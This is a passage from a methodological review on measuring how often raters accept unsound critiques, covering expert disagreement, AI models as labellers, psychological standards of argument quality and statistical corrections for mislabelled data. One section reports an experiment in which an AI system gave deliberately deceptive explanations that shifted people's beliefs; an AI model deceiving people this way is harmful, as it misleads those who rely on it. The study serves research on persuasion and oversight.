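An author's reply is still useful because an expert can look up the passage it cites and ignore its conclusion. Ryu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on argued critiques were closer to the annotators' when it was given the replies, though the annotators had been free to read the same replies.

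### Why experts disagree

The disputed cases suggest four main reasons why two experts disagree: misreading, missing knowledge, vague critiques and differing standards. No one has counted how often each one leads to a disagreement.

Disputes caused by misreading are the easiest to resolve. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on future air quality in China failed to correct a known bias in its climate models. A scientist replied with the line numbers of the passage where the paper describes the correction. Critics often make this kind of mistake, and Deng and colleagues found that most disputes between reviewers and authors came from misunderstandings or missed details. Experts who label critiques can miss a passage too, but a colleague can show it to them, which should settle the dispute.

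Showing an expert the passage may not help if they lack the relevant knowledge. One AI reviewer called a statistical method internally inconsistent because the paper set up a complicated optimisation problem and then replaced it with a simple cut-off rule. Both scientists rejected the critique because this is a standard shortcut in that field. Someone from a neighbouring field could read the same pages carefully and still accept the critique. The remedy is a better-matched expert or a reference that explains the practice.

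Vague critiques leave each expert to decide what the critic meant. A human reviewer wrote that several figures "are not referred to in the main text". Both scientists marked this critique as correct, although the text referred to all six main figures. Kim and colleagues think the scientists took it to mean that the paper did not discuss the figures properly. The label is wrong if the critique is read literally, even though the experts agreed on it, so a rater who checked the references and rejected the critique would appear to have ignored a sound objection. Ryu and colleagues' annotators also agreed least about critiques that gave no reasons, such as one that said only that a paper's findings were "somewhat trivial". The median alpha was 0.39 for these critiques and 0.46 for those that gave reasons.

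Experts may also agree on the facts but apply different standards. GPT-5.2 generated a critique that a particle-physics paper lacked the details outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. A scientist agreed that the details were missing but considered the critique irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory behind the work, keeps such details internally and does not expect authors to publish them. Someone who thinks all science should be reproducible by outsiders could reasonably call the same omission a fault.

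In another case, a critique of an astronomy paper objected to a formula the paper had not used. One expert rejected the critique for that reason, but the other accepted it because the broader concern, about applying a relationship from low radio frequencies to measurements at high ones, still seemed fair.

Experts seem to disagree more about standards than about facts. Before their main study, Ryu and colleagues had three students say which review comments they thought were poor and why. At least two students usually agreed when the complaint was that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper or asked a question it already answered, but complaints that a comment was minor, unclear or outside the paper's scope usually came from only one student. Kim and colleagues' scientists likewise agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time.

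When experts disagree about the standard for judging a critique, more discussion may not settle the matter. The experimenter can prevent some of these disagreements by deciding beforehand whether experts should judge a critique by its literal claim or its broader concern, and whether they should take the norms of the field into account. Raters need the same instructions as the experts. If raters disagree with the gold label only because they used a different standard, their answers are weak evidence about how gullible they are.

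### Models as labellers

Producing these labels mainly takes expert time, so several researchers have tested whether a language model could do the labelling. Kim and colleagues gave three models the 908 doubly labelled critiques, the papers and any available code, and asked them to answer the scientists' questions.

| Labeller | Agreement with first expert | Agreement with second expert | Average |
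|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 82.9% | 82.2% |

High agreement with the experts on a set like this is weak evidence that a model can find unsound critiques. The experts called 88.9% of the critiques correct on average, so a labeller who called every critique correct without reading it would agree with them that often and miss every unsound one. The labeller's agreement rate would be higher than the 85.8% between the two experts, the figure that makes Claude Opus 4.7 look as good as a human expert.

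Kim and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's errors on critiques that both experts had labelled the same way. They list 41 critiques that the model rejected and the experts accepted, and 13 that the model accepted and the experts rejected. The list is probably incomplete, since the agreement rates imply about 97 such errors. Even so, the 13 make up more than a third of the 36 critiques that both experts called incorrect.

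GPT-5.4 often rejected a sound critique because the paper dealt with part of the problem. One reviewer asked for sample sizes to appear in a consistent place. GPT-5.4 labelled this incorrect because the text usually gave them, although the reviewer had asked for consistency. Its labels for some critiques also depended on the same reviewer's other critiques. Once it had classed a reviewer as discussing the wrong paper, it rejected that reviewer's comments about the right one. An experimenter can avoid this second problem by having the model label each critique in a separate session.

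Any two of the three models agreed on significance at least 85% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the two experts. Models may share a standard that experts do not, so a majority vote among them could repeat a mistake they share.

PeerReview Bench, Kim and colleagues' automated test for AI reviewers, covers 78 of the original papers and gives two scores, one of which depends on a model's labels. *Recall* is the share of the best human critiques (those that are correct, significant and well supported) that the AI reviewer also makes. *Precision* is the share of the AI reviewer's critiques that a model labels as correct, significant and well supported. Kim and colleagues say both experts had to approve each of these human critiques, but only 27 papers had a second expert, so most of the benchmark must rely on one expert's judgement.

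The labelling model seems to judge critiques more leniently than the scientists did. It gave GPT-5.2 a precision of 88.9%, whereas the scientists considered only 60.0% of GPT-5.2's critiques correct, significant and well supported. The figures were 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark uses newly generated reviews and leaves out four papers, but these changes seem unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's gap of 29 percentage points. The gap also varies too much between AI reviewers for an experimenter to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

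Earlier models did worse on Ryu and colleagues' labels. When GPT-5 labelled a review comment misinformed, the annotators agreed 42% of the time, and GPT-5 found 57% of the comments they considered misinformed. In Ou and colleagues' pilot, adding the model o3-mini as an extra annotator raised alpha for whether critiques were well founded from 0.13 to 0.17 (using the table's figures). The model agreed with the human annotators about as much as they agreed with each other, which was very little.

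All of these models now have stronger successors, which may make fewer mistakes. An experimenter can test a new model on the critiques that experts have jointly rejected, mixed with an equal number they have jointly accepted, so that it can't score well by always answering "correct". Until a model does well on such a test, it is more useful for finding relevant passages and suspicious critiques than for assigning final labels.

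The type of error matters as well as the number. Ten of the 13 unsound critiques that GPT-5.4 accepted came from AI reviewers, and they tended to use precise, confident technical language. One claimed that a paper's method was mathematically impossible because of "the identifiability problem inherent in compositional data". The problem is real, but the paper had dealt with it. Language like this may well persuade human raters too. If the model that supplies the gold labels accepts such a critique, a rater who is persuaded by it will be marked correct.

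## Arguments of fixed quality in psychological experiments

Psychologists were studying whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones long before anyone studied this with critiques of AI output. They needed a standard for an argument's quality before they could say that people had misjudged it. The three main standards have been expert opinion, the rules of logic, and whether the argument's conclusion is correct.

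### Why popularity is not enough

Social psychologists who study persuasion have often used a simpler method. They show draft arguments to a pilot group and call the ones it finds convincing "strong". Hahn (2020) objects in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that this shows only that a particular group found the arguments convincing, not that it should have. Hahn had developed this objection with Mike Oaksford.

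A bigger pilot group wouldn't help establish whether an argument is good, because a fallacy seems better than it is and may fool most people. If an experimenter defined a good argument as one that persuades most people, the experiment could never show that most people are gullible.

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a recent series of experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann in which popularity and quality diverged. The researchers wrote good and bad arguments for political claims. The good ones gave statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. A pilot group of 49 people, mostly Democrats, compared the arguments side by side and confirmed that the good ones looked better.

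In the main experiments, people rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with the claim affected the ratings about three times as much. That ratio depends on the materials, and quality would probably have mattered more if the bad arguments had been worse. A third experiment added bad arguments in which some of the evidence supported the claim and the rest opposed it. To the researchers' surprise, people rated these self-contradictory arguments above appeals to authority, so they would have been labelled better if popularity had been the standard.

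The third experiment also included a comparison that needs no standard of quality. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each self-contradictory argument used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with different conclusions, and people on each side preferred their own version. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, similarly found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes to immigrants. These comparisons show that opinions affect ratings, but not which ratings are right, so they can't be used to calculate a gullibility rate.

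### A panel of eight experts

Keith Stanovich and Richard West's Argument Evaluation Test (1997) uses experts' ratings as its standard. In each of its 23 items, a character called Dale states a belief and gives a reason for it. A critic objects, Dale replies, and the test-taker rates the reply from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). Test-takers are told to assume that the facts cited by Dale and the critic are correct.

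In one item, Dale wants the government to keep developing a jet engine that could save $1.5 billion of fuel over ten years. The critic points out that finishing it will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that the government has already spent $4 billion, and that stopping now would waste it. This is the sunk cost fallacy, because the $4 billion is gone either way and continuing would lose at least another $500 million.

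The "correct" rating for each reply is the median of eight experts' ratings. Stanovich and West call this an "operationally defined standard" in a passage quoted in *How to test rationality?*, a philosophy forum discussion. The experts' median for Dale's reply about the engine was 1.5. On one item with that median, participants' average rating was slightly more generous, at 1.93.

Participants also said how far they agreed with each of Dale's claims. Stanovich and West then used regression, a method for estimating the separate effects of several influences, to find out what each participant's ratings depended on:

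*rating* = *a* + *b*<sub>Q</sub> × *experts' median* + *b*<sub>P</sub> × *participant's prior belief* + *error*

The coefficient *b*<sub>Q</sub> measures how closely the participant's ratings follow the experts' with prior belief held constant, and *b*<sub>P</sub> measures how much agreeing with Dale raises the rating with the experts' median held constant. If the experts gave two replies a 2 each, and a participant gave a 3 to the one that defended a welcome claim and a 2 to the other, the difference would raise *b*<sub>P</sub>. A participant who judges arguments on their merits should have a high *b*<sub>Q</sub> and a *b*<sub>P</sub> near zero.

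This works only if the experts' own opinions haven't affected their ratings. Suppose they have, and the experts' median is *T* + *cE*, where *T* is the true strength of the reply, *E* is how far the experts agree with the claim (negative if they disagree), and *c* is the size of their bias. Now take a participant who rates every reply at exactly *T*, but whose opinions are the opposite of the experts', so that *P* = −*E*. This participant's ratings equal the experts' median plus *cP*, so the regression gives them a *b*<sub>P</sub> of *c* even though they have no bias. A participant who shares both the experts' opinions and their bias gets a *b*<sub>P</sub> of zero and appears unbiased.

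Stanovich had a related problem with another of his measures, a questionnaire on open-minded thinking. The College Fix, an American student news site, reported that he and Maggie Toplak were "startled" by how strong the negative correlation was between its scores and religious belief. They re-examined their own studies in a paper on the need for intellectual diversity in psychology. The case shows that careful researchers can overlook a slant in their own materials for years, though it isn't evidence of how the eight experts voted. An experimenter can guard against such a slant by choosing experts who disagree about the claims, and by recording their beliefs to see whether those beliefs predict their ratings.

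The medians also hide disagreement. With eight ratings, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth in order, so a median of 1.5 means four experts rated Dale's reply about the engine "very weak" and the other four rated it higher. One contributor to *How to test rationality?* thought the four who rated it higher were wrong, since the reply is a textbook fallacy. Another replied that cancelling such a project could have costs of its own, although Dale doesn't mention any. Some items have a median of 2.5, which means the panel split evenly over whether the reply was weak or strong. An experimenter who needs yes-or-no labels would have to drop those items.

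Other researchers build the weakness into the argument instead of asking a panel to find it. For the Argument Judgement Test, described in *The ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts* (2019), Münchow, Richter and colleagues wrote two psychology texts containing 20 plausible arguments and 10 with common fallacies, such as circular reasoning or a false choice between two options. University students marked each argument plausible or implausible, then named the fallacy in each one they rejected. The second step shows whether they rejected an argument for the right reason.

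A student who called every argument plausible would get two-thirds of the answers right, so Münchow and colleagues also calculated a score called *d*′. It compares how often students rejected the bad arguments with how often they rejected the good ones, much as *s* − *g* compares acceptance rates. The choice of analysis can affect the results. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) analysed their ratings with a method of this kind and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones, but this did not match their other analysis of the same data.

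Writing fallacies into the material has the same weakness as planting flaws, because the rest of the material may not be as good as its author thinks. Münchow and colleagues had to drop one "plausible" argument after realising that readers could mistake its wording for a fallacy.

### Valid and invalid arguments

Logic seems to offer a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk" is valid, although whales don't walk. Here is an invalid argument with a true conclusion:

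- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The argument is invalid. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and cheap cigarettes also existed, both premises would be true but the conclusion would be false.

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) used arguments like these to study *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. They varied validity and believability separately and asked people whether each conclusion followed logically. If we treat valid arguments as the good ones, the acceptance rates across their experiments give *s* and *g* directly.

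| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted (*s*) | Invalid arguments accepted (*g*) | *s* − *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% | 18 points |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% | 46 points |

The same people look very gullible or hardly gullible, depending on whether the conclusion is believable. An experimenter should therefore expect *g* to depend heavily on the plausibility of the faults alleged in the unsound critiques, and should make the sound critiques equally plausible. But these rates may not carry over to ordinary critiques. In 2012, Valerie Thompson and Evans found that people's belief bias with formal arguments doesn't predict their belief bias with informal ones.

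### AI explanations that do or don't follow

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, applied the distinction between truth and validity in an experiment on AI persuasion. Each of the 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. Half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a verdict ("This is FALSE"), while others also saw a reason for it.

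Each author independently checked whether GPT-3's reasons were true, following a professional fact-checker's instructions, and whether the verdict followed from them. They then compared answers and settled on a label. They discarded explanations until they had roughly equal numbers of true and false ones, and of valid and invalid ones. The final set contained 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

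Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than deceptive verdicts given without a reason. But people found the deceptive explanations less credible when the verdict didn't follow from the reason. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The deceptive explanation called the headline true because the organisation had announced a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. The headline wouldn't follow even if the organisation had announced that tour.

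This is some evidence that people respond to the logic of an explanation, not just to its presence. It would be stronger if Danry and colleagues had written a valid and an invalid version of each explanation. They selected explanations from GPT-3's output, so the valid and invalid ones may also have differed in other ways. They also had GPT-4 estimate how likely the public would be to think each reason supported the verdict. This estimate is a forecast of what people will find convincing, so it can't serve as a label for what should convince them.

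One of their published examples appears to have its labels reversed. It lists the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The "honest" explanation says that the box is painted matte black, and the "deceptive" one says that it is bright orange, to make it easier to find after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment used the labels as printed, a participant who learned this from the AI system was recorded as deceived. One trivia statement out of 28 couldn't produce the overall result, and the headlines formed a separate part of the experiment, but the example shows how an error can get past several independent checks.

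### What validity leaves out

A valid argument can still have a false premise. The early ferry critique from the reading quiz is valid when spelled out: the ferry that Marta missed left early, nobody misses an early departure because of oversleeping, so oversleeping wasn't why she missed it. The conclusion is true, but the critique is unsound because the ferry left on time.

False premises also make raters harder to assess. Someone who rejects the argument about whales makes a mistake if the task is to assume the premises and judge what follows. Outside the laboratory, it is sensible to reason that whales don't walk, so one of the premises must be wrong. Raters of AI output also need to consider whether premises are true, so scoring them on validity alone would penalise them for using what they know.

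An argument can be good without being deductively valid, and Hahn points out that most everyday arguments are not valid. "No trial has found side effects, so the drug is safe" is invalid no matter how many trials there have been, but fifty thorough trials support its conclusion far better than one sloppy trial does. If validity were the standard, most good objections to a summary or a research paper would count as bad arguments.

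Hahn prefers a standard based on probability. A piece of evidence is *diagnostic* if it is more likely to turn up when a claim is true than when it is false:

*likelihood ratio* = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose a harmful drug would produce visible side effects in half of all trials, and a safe drug in none. With no trials, there would be no reported side effects whether the drug was safe or harmful, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the argument is worthless. One trial without side effects gives a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and ten independent trials without side effects give 1 ÷ 0.5<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Someone who initially thought the drug was equally likely to be safe or harmful should be 67% confident that it is safe after one such trial, and 99.9% confident after ten.

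The likelihood ratio also works for critiques. The models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment criticised every report, so the existence of a criticism had a likelihood ratio of 1.

Unlike validity, this probabilistic standard comes in degrees and depends on the argument's content. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and Hahn acknowledges that neither logic nor probability theory can establish whether the premises are true. Experimenters can use probability theory to decide what to ask experts, but they still need the experts' judgments. People with different background knowledge may also reasonably assign different strengths to the same argument, so a disagreement like the one among Yousefi and colleagues' participants isn't by itself proof of bias.

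### Arguments for correct answers

The remaining standard is whether the conclusion is correct, which is also the basis of answer-derived labels. The best evidence on how closely this standard matches people's judgements of reasoning comes from a Melbourne project. For *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) collected 279 written arguments from teams of 5 to 21 people. The teams had 48 hours to solve problems with known answers, including logic puzzles, probability questions and photographs to locate on a map.

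Raters read a problem and two teams' arguments, then chose the one they thought was better justified. They didn't know how large the teams were or which answer was more accurate. The 218 novices were online workers, and the six experts had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning. The study's abstract gives two pairs of results that are easy to confuse:

| What the raters chose | Novices | Experts |
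|---|---|---|
| The argument for the more accurate answer | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| The argument from a team of 21 over one from a team of 5 | 82% | 85% |

The higher figures estimate how often raters preferred the largest teams' arguments to the smallest teams', whatever the answers were, so they don't measure whether raters recognised a correct answer. Larger teams may well reason better, but many members were idle, and team size is at best an indirect sign of quality. Citing the study as showing that experts pick the correct argument 85% of the time would overstate the result by more than ten percentage points.

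Even the lower figures need care, because they leave out pairs in which both answers were equally accurate, and the experts judged only nine of the problems. On a matched set of arguments about those nine problems, novices chose the more accurate answer 66% of the time and experts 76%. An earlier report, *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (2022), gives 68% and 78%, because it defined the more accurate answer as the one closest to the correct solution and compared this with the majority's choice instead of each rater's.

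The averages also hide large differences between problems.

| Problem | Novices chose the more accurate answer | Experts chose the more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a visual pattern | 98% | 93% |
| Criticising an argument, first problem | 87% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 77% | 92% |
| Locating a photograph, first problem | 60% | 65% |
| Simple probability | 52% | 44% |
| Criticising an argument, second problem | 36% | Not tested |

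Raters could see each problem, so they could solve the easy ones themselves and choose whichever argument agreed with their answer. A score of 98% on the visual pattern may therefore be weak evidence of their ability to judge reasoning.

Raters can't easily do this with the probability problem. A stranger belongs to one of two groups of 100 people and has no flying licence. In group A, 20% have a licence, and in group B, 60% do. The task is to find the probability that the stranger belongs to group A. One team counted 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, and correctly answered 80/120, or 67%. Another team wrote a much longer argument that defined its symbols and applied Bayes' theorem, but they calculated the probability for someone who *has* a licence and got 25%. Only about 7% of the teams' answers to this problem were correct, and even the experts did no better than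 chance at choosing the more accurate answer.

Longer arguments tended to support more accurate answers across the nine problems, so raters could have gained some of their accuracy just by favouring length. But novices' choices predicted accuracy better than word count did, and experts' choices predicted it better still, which suggests that both groups noticed something beyond length.

As in the debates about stories, a rater who preferred the argument for a worse answer was not necessarily wrong, because the other team may have guessed correctly and explained its answer badly. Marcoci and colleagues expected correct answers to come with better arguments. On average they seem to, but not reliably enough to label individual arguments by whether their answers are correct.

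### Who counts as gullible

The three standards give different results in simple cases. The table below shows whether accepting each argument counts as a mistake under each standard.

| Argument accepted | Expert panel | Validity | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk." | Probably a mistake | Not a mistake | A mistake |
| "Whales live in the sea, so they are mammals." | Probably a mistake | A mistake | Not a mistake |
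| "Fifty careful trials found no side effects, so the drug is safe." The drug is safe. | Probably not a mistake | A mistake | Not a mistake |
| The same argument, but a rare side effect appears years later. | Probably not a mistake | A mistake | A mistake |

The definition of a sound critique used for AI output is closest to the standard of a correct conclusion, but also requires the reasons to be true. Under this definition, the argument in the last row would be unsound because the drug turned out to be harmful. Yet someone who accepted it before the side effect appeared was following the evidence. To avoid counting such people as gullible, an experimenter should record which evidence refutes each unsound critique and whether raters had access to that evidence.

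## How wrong labels distort measured gullibility

When experts label a sound critique "unsound", raters who correctly accept it look gullible. How far this distorts the results depends on how many labels are wrong and whether raters tend to make the same mistakes as the experts. The calculation is simple if they don't, so that case comes first.

### The basic formulas

Two numbers describe the errors in a set of labels:

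- *e*<sub>u</sub> = the share of critiques labelled unsound that are truly sound
- *e*<sub>s</sub> = the share of critiques labelled sound that are truly unsound

Assume that a rater accepts every truly sound critique with the same probability, *s*, and every truly unsound one with the same probability, *g*, whatever the label. The critiques labelled unsound are then a mixture. Most are truly unsound, and the rater accepts these at the rate *g*, but a share *e*<sub>u</sub> are sound, and the rater accepts these at the rate *s*. The measured gullibility rate, *g*′, is the weighted average. The measured sound-acceptance rate, *s*′, works the same way:

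*g*′ = (1 − *e*<sub>u</sub>)*g* + *e*<sub>u</sub>*s*

*s*′ = (1 − *e*<sub>s</sub>)*s* + *e*<sub>s</sub>*g*

Subtracting one from the other gives the measured discrimination:

*s*′ − *g*′ = (1 − *e*<sub>u</sub> − *e*<sub>s</sub>)(*s* − *g*)

If a rater accepts sound critiques more often than unsound ones, wrong labels raise measured gullibility and lower measured sound-acceptance, so measured discrimination shrinks towards zero. It changes sign only if *e*<sub>u</sub> and *e*<sub>s</sub> add up to more than 1, meaning that critiques labelled unsound are more likely to be sound than those labelled sound.

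Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that is sometimes wrong. In experiments on raters, the rater corresponds to the new test and the expert's label to the old one. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) points out that treating the old test as perfect exaggerates the new one's errors. For example, computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct.

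### Why rare unsound critiques cause trouble

Suppose a set contains 900 sound and 100 unsound critiques, close to the mix that scientists in Kim and colleagues' study reported in real reviews. Suppose also that experts mislabel 5% of each kind, and that a rater with an *s* of 0.8 and a *g* of 0.2 reads the whole set.

| Experts' label | Truly sound | Truly unsound | Total | Accepted by the rater |
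|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 855 | 5 | 860 | 685 (79.7%) |
| Unsound | 45 | 95 | 140 | 55 (39.3%) |

Although the experts are right 95% of the time, 45 of the 140 critiques they labelled unsound are sound. The rater accepts 36 of those 45, along with 19 of the 95 that are truly unsound. Measured gullibility is therefore 55/140, or about 39%, almost twice the true rate of 20%, while the measured acceptance rate for sound critiques hardly changes.

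The difference comes from the sizes of the two groups. Five per cent of 900 is 45, which is a lot to add to a group of 95, while 5% of 100 is only 5, which makes little difference to a group of 855. With the same experts and the same rater, the distortion grows quickly as unsound critiques become rarer:

| Truly unsound critiques in the set | "Unsound" labels that are wrong (*e*<sub>u</sub>) | Measured gullibility (true rate 20%) |
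|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 23% |
| 25% | 14% | 28% |
| 10% | 32% | 39% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 72% | 63% |

Hui and Walter's data on two skin tests for tuberculosis show the same effect. In an American school district, 18 of 555 people tested positive on the standard Mantoux test, and the newer Tine test missed 4 of them, or 22%. In a sanatorium, 918 of 1,322 people tested positive on the Mantoux test, and the Tine test missed 31, or 3.4%. Allowing for errors in both tests, Hui and Walter estimated that the Tine test misses 3.1% of cases. The Tine test looked worse in the school district because few people there had tuberculosis. By their estimates, the Mantoux test wrongly flags 0.7% of healthy people, so three or four of the 18 would have been healthy.

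One remedy, which Hui and Walter credit to Greenberg and Jekel, is to measure each error rate in a population where the relevant group is large. Gullibility would then be measured on a set with many unsound critiques, such as one built from planted flaws.

An error rate of 5% may also be optimistic. Two experts who each mislabelled about 7.7% of critiques, independently of each other, would disagree on 14.2% of them, the rate Kim and colleagues observed. If the experts erred equally often on sound and unsound critiques, only about 4% of the critiques were unsound, and two-thirds of a single expert's "Not Correct" labels were wrong. The rater in the example would then have a measured gullibility of about 60%. These estimates are rough because some disagreements were about standards and the experts may have been stricter with one kind of critique than the other.

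### Working backwards

An experimenter who knows the label error shares can recover the true rate by solving the two formulas for *g*:

*g* = [(1 − *e*<sub>s</sub>)*g*′ − *e*<sub>u</sub>*s*′] ÷ (1 − *e*<sub>u</sub> − *e*<sub>s</sub>)

In the example, this is (0.994 × 0.393 − 0.321 × 0.797) ÷ 0.673 = 0.20. The formula extends a straight line through the results for the two groups. In the group labelled unsound, 32.1% of critiques are sound and the rater accepts 39.3%. In the group labelled sound, 99.4% are sound and the rater accepts 79.7%. Acceptance therefore rises by 0.6 percentage points for each extra percentage point of sound critiques, and the rater would accept 20% of a group with no sound critiques.

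To use the formula, the experimenter has to find *e*<sub>u</sub> and *e*<sub>s</sub>, which depend on how common unsound critiques are. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, solved the equivalent problem for disease. If experts wrongly label a share *a* of sound critiques as unsound, and a share *b* of unsound critiques as sound, then:

true share unsound = (share labelled unsound − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

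In the example, the experts label 14% of the critiques unsound, so the true share of unsound critiques is (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 10%. The experts mislabel 45 of the 900 sound critiques, so *e*<sub>u</sub> is 45/140.

The correction is very sensitive to the assumed error rates when unsound critiques are rare. Suppose the experimenter has the results above but doesn't know the experts' true error rate:

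| Assumed expert error rate | Corrected gullibility |
|---|---|
| 3% | 30% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 7% | 5% |
| 8% | −7% |

The negative figure is impossible, so the experimenter can at least rule out an error rate of 8% if the other assumptions hold and the sample is large. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) recommends leaving values that give impossible results out of a sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation under a range of assumptions.

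The correction may rest on little evidence, as their own example shows. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the test's false positive rate, which researchers had estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If two of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been below zero.

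Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to scores from AI judges. They estimate the judge's error rates from a *calibration set*, a smaller group of items that people have also labelled. In one of their examples, a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 such items, even with unlimited AI judgements. They assume that people either agree about the calibration items or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. If an experimenter's experts still disagree, there are no undisputed labels for calculating the error rates.

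Hui and Walter's method does not need error-free labels. It applies two fallible tests to two populations in which the condition has different prevalences. Each population's table of results provides three independent proportions, and the six together are just enough to estimate two error rates for each test and the two prevalences. An experimenter could have the same experts and raters judge critiques from two sources, one with many more unsound critiques than the other. The method requires the experts' and raters' errors to be independent, and their error rates to be the same for both sources. But experts may well find one source's critiques easier to check, as the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study seem to have found with the AI reviewers' critiques.

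### When experts and raters make the same mistakes

Experts' labelling mistakes are often not independent of raters' mistakes. A false critique in fluent technical language may fool the expert who labels it for the same reason that it fools a rater.

Suppose raters accept 20 of 100 unsound critiques, so that true gullibility is 20%. Experts label every sound critique correctly but mislabel ten of the unsound ones as sound, and all ten are among the 20 that raters accept. That leaves 90 critiques labelled unsound, of which raters accept ten, so measured gullibility is 10/90, or 11%. The measured rate is too low because it excludes the most persuasive unsound critiques. If the experts had instead mislabelled ten unsound critiques at random, raters would have accepted about 18 of the remaining 90, and the measured rate would still be about 20%.

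The correction formula can't fix this, even if the experimenter knows exactly how many labels are wrong. No critique labelled unsound is actually sound, so *e*<sub>u</sub> is zero and the formula gives 11% again.

Some labellers err almost entirely by accepting what they should reject. The AI judge that Zhu tested accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. If it judged critiques the same way, it would accept about ten of the 100 unsound ones and reject about one of the 900 sound ones. Under the basic formulas, its labels would put gullibility at about 21%, a much smaller distortion than that caused by the experts who erred on 5% of each kind. In practice, the distortion also depends on whether raters fall for the same ten unsound critiques. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors Zhu's judge made, so its mistakes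 were not random.

Shared mistakes can make a useless rater look good. Suppose a rater judges 100 sound and 100 unsound critiques by tossing a coin, and accepts 50 of each. Experts mislabel 30 of each kind, and their wrong labels all happen to match the rater's answers. The group labelled sound then contains 70 sound critiques, of which the rater accepted 50, and 30 unsound ones, all of which the rater accepted. The measured *s* is therefore 80% and, by the same reasoning, the measured *g* is 20%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a coin-tossing classifier against a standard with 30% shared errors, and the classifier also scored fairly high.

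Real overlap is unlikely to be that complete, but partial overlap can still distort the measurement. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96%, because it tends to miss the same patients as the test used to check it.

Shared errors can affect sound critiques too. In the set of 1,000, experts labelled 45 sound critiques unsound. If those critiques look wrong to everyone, raters might accept only nine of them instead of 36. Measured gullibility would then be 28/140, or 20%, which happens to match the true rate. Independent errors inflate measured gullibility and shared ones reduce it, so an experimenter who knows only that some labels are wrong can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

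Walter and Irwig (1988) reviewed this kind of problem in medicine in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, and expected shared errors to be common. Clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients, and borderline cases are hard for everyone. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two ways of correcting a test's measured accuracy when the standard is imperfect. The better one worked well in simulations with independent errors, but both performed poorly when the errors were clearly related. Even with independent errors, the better method sometimes gave impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people had the condition. The proportion of sound critiques in a real set may well be that extreme.

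Preventing shared errors is therefore better than correcting for them. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable when two tests work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Labels from planted flaws and test suites don't depend on how convincing a critique sounds. An expert who reads only the same critique and text as the rater is more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Comparing raters and comparing critiques

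Experimenters often care less about the exact gullibility rate than about which group of raters is more gullible. If two groups judge the same set, and their responses depend only on true soundness, the measured difference between groups A and B is:

*g*′<sub>A</sub> − *g*′<sub>B</sub> = (1 − *e*<sub>u</sub>)(*g*<sub>A</sub> − *g*<sub>B</sub>) + *e*<sub>u</sub>(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)

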